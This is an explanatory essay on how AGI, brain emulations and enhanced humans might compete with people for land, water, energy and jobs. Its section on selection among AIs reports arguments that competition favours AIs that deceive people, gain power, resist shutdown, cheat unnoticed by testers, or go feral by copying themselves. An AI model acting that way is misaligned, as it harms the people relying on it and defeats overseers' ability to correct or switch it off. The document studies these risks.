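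Humans need food and an AGI running on chips would need electricity, so they would compete indirectly, mainly for water and land. Some large data centres evaporate millions of litres of water a day for cooling. A hectare of wheat with an average yield produces about 1.6 kilowatts of food energy, enough for 16 people, while solar panels on the same hectare would supply around 100 kilowatts of electricity. An AGI might therefore compete with people for farmland even if it had no use for food.

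It would rarely need that field, however. Solar farms producing 485 TWh a year would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, equal to 0.035% of the world's cropland, and they could stand in deserts where nobody can grow wheat. The danger would come from growth, as in the last column of the table. Demand would have to increase about 2,800-fold before the solar farms needed an area equal to all cropland. If demand kept doubling about every five years, the rate the agency forecast, that would take a little under 60 years, though nothing guarantees that growth will last so long.

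Emulated people would need the same resources as other software, but much more of them at first. The 4,500 to 9,000 chips that could hold a model of a human brain would use about 6 to 13 megawatts, at least 300,000 times as much as the brain does. Cultured neurons need sugar, warmth and clean fluid, but only in tiny amounts, because nobody can yet grow large cultures. An altered animal would need food and somewhere to live, so its needs would overlap with ours more than a computer's would, but it could multiply only as fast as its species breeds.

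### Would machines make the planet unfit for life?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that the material matters more than this comparison suggests. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, applies to an AGI that can maintain itself without people. Such a system would constantly repair, replace and redesign its parts. Some parts would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that helped them last or multiply, and those parts would become more common whatever goals the designers had given the system. Because artificial parts and living bodies need different conditions, Landry and Ellen conclude that the system would eventually change the environment to suit its hardware, and life would die out. They don't think the AGI could prevent this, because its parts would have more effects than it could model or correct.

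Some evidence suggests that machines and organisms suit different conditions. Microsoft kept servers in a sealed container of dry nitrogen on the seabed for two years, and reported in 2020 that they had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. People would suffocate in that atmosphere. Life has also transformed the planet unintentionally. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive.

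The step about control is the weakest. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by measuring the temperature and responding, without a model of the air currents. Similarly, an AGI that cared about people could monitor the oxygen in the air and act if the level began to fall, without tracing every cause. It could also protect its goals from copying errors by storing three copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of an error would fall to about three in a trillion.

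Landry and Ellen could answer that a thermostat corrects only what it measures. For example, chemists introduced CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, decades before anyone discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer. But governments then agreed to phase them out, and the ozone layer is recovering. Landry and Ellen have identified a pressure that a self-sufficient machine civilisation would have to resist, but they haven't shown how strong it would be or that the machines would fail to resist it. The pressure would also differ for an AGI made of living tissue, which would itself need water and oxygen.

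### Selection among AIs

Selection could also shape what AIs do long before they can maintain themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, new versions keep features of old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expects competition between companies and between governments to favour AIs that deceive people, gain power and resist being switched off. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to earn its owner more money.

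*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. By that definition, an AI that helps engineers build more capable but less understandable AIs is behaving selfishly, even if it has no motives.

Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 AI agents has a selfish trait, and that in each generation companies make 10% more copies of those agents than of the others. After 100 generations, the ratio of selfish to unselfish agents has increased by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and 93% of agents have the trait.

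In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this kind of selection is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to develop and sell, and they can choose obedient ones, as breeders have often favoured docile dogs. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models and copying itself. Competition also doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it.

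Suppose developers in the example find and withdraw 20% of the selfish agents in each generation. The trait's growth factor then falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the trait disappears. Withdrawing more than about 9% would be enough. So the dispute is partly about whether people can detect the trait often enough and are willing to act when they do.

Boudry and Friederich quote a remark of Darwin's that counts against their optimism: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who remove the agents they catch cheating will also favour any that cheat unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent which deliberately hides selfish aims must already have them, so selection can't explain those aims. That is right about deliberate deception, but an agent can benefit from a flaw its testers miss without having planned to.

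Boudry and Friederich also admit that breeding doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AIs for aggression. They agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Artificial evolution that escaped onto the internet would be the clearest example of this.

### Humans and AIs as one lineage

Competitors sometimes merge. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in plant and animal cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The cell and its mitochondria now reproduce together, so neither gains from destroying the other. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* considers whether people and AI could also become a single unit that evolves as a whole.

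Rainey describes three possibilities. An AI that never reproduces could change which people thrive, as other technologies have. AIs that reproduce on their own could become partners of humans, though their interests might diverge. Or parents could pass AI systems on to their children. In his example, institutions ensure that every child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Families with more helpful AIs might then have more surviving children, and natural selection would act on person and AI together.

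Such a partnership would align their interests only as long as the AI spread mainly through human families. Unlike mitochondria, which can't readily move to another host, software can be copied in minutes. An AI that could spread faster through data centres would gain little from a family having more children. Human generations are also so long that selection on human-AI pairs would take centuries.

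Rainey gives transmissible cancer as an example of how this can go wrong. Tasmanian devils spread one such cancer by biting each other. Its cells descend from those of a single animal but now reproduce separately, harming the devils they live in. Something that originates within a lineage can therefore come to compete with it.

### Would trade protect people?

People who are worse than an AGI at every job could still have something to trade with it, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can manage 1 design or 5 repairs. The AGI gives up 10 designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If she trades each repair for 5 designs, she gets 25 designs an hour instead of making 1, and the AGI gives up 5 designs per repair instead of 10.

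But this price depends on the AGI's time being scarce. Suppose its owner can run another copy, including the robot arm it uses for repairs, for 40 cents an hour. That copy does 100 repairs an hour, so each costs 0.4 cents, and nobody will pay a person more. Her hourly wage is then at most

(5 / 100) × $0.40 = $0.02

She would earn 16 cents for an eight-hour day, while the World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. She would still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but she couldn't live on the pay. If machines bid up the price of land or energy, her food could cost more too.

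Horses were in a similar position. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still have done some work, but it was often worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property. People can also prefer one another's company, and some customers will pay for a human nurse or musician even if a machine is cheaper.

Ownership would probably protect people better than wages. Someone with shares in the companies that run AGIs could grow richer even as the value of her work fell to almost nothing. Robin Hanson expects this in an economy of brain emulations, which he thinks would multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, while ordinary people lived on their investments. People who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support or charity. All of this assumes that courts can enforce property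 rights against whoever controls the AGIs, or against the AGIs themselves. If they can't, a much stronger party might take what it wants instead of buying it. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it explains only why trading is better than not trading.

### Rivals with the same needs

Enhanced people would need the same food, water and housing as everyone else, so they would compete with ordinary people for almost all the same resources. In the Lotka–Volterra model, if the competition coefficients α and β are both 1, the population with even a slightly larger carrying capacity, K, eventually eliminates the other.

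That prediction assumes two separate populations. Enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, friends and spouses, and would live under the same laws as everyone else. Their children would inherit half their genes from each parent, so any advantage would spread and become diluted. Embryo selection might add only a few IQ points, and siblings who differ by more than that seldom deprive each other of the resources they need to live.

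Ordinary people and people produced by selection would compete most directly for things that are scarce by nature, such as places at leading universities and positions of power. If mainly rich parents paid for selection, it would add to the advantages their children already have. Many rounds of selection could create a wider gap, particularly if the people it produced had children mostly with one another. Ordinary people would then need the more capable group to keep treating them as fellow citizens. History gives reason to worry, because European colonists had the same needs as the peoples they conquered and could have children with them, but still took their land.
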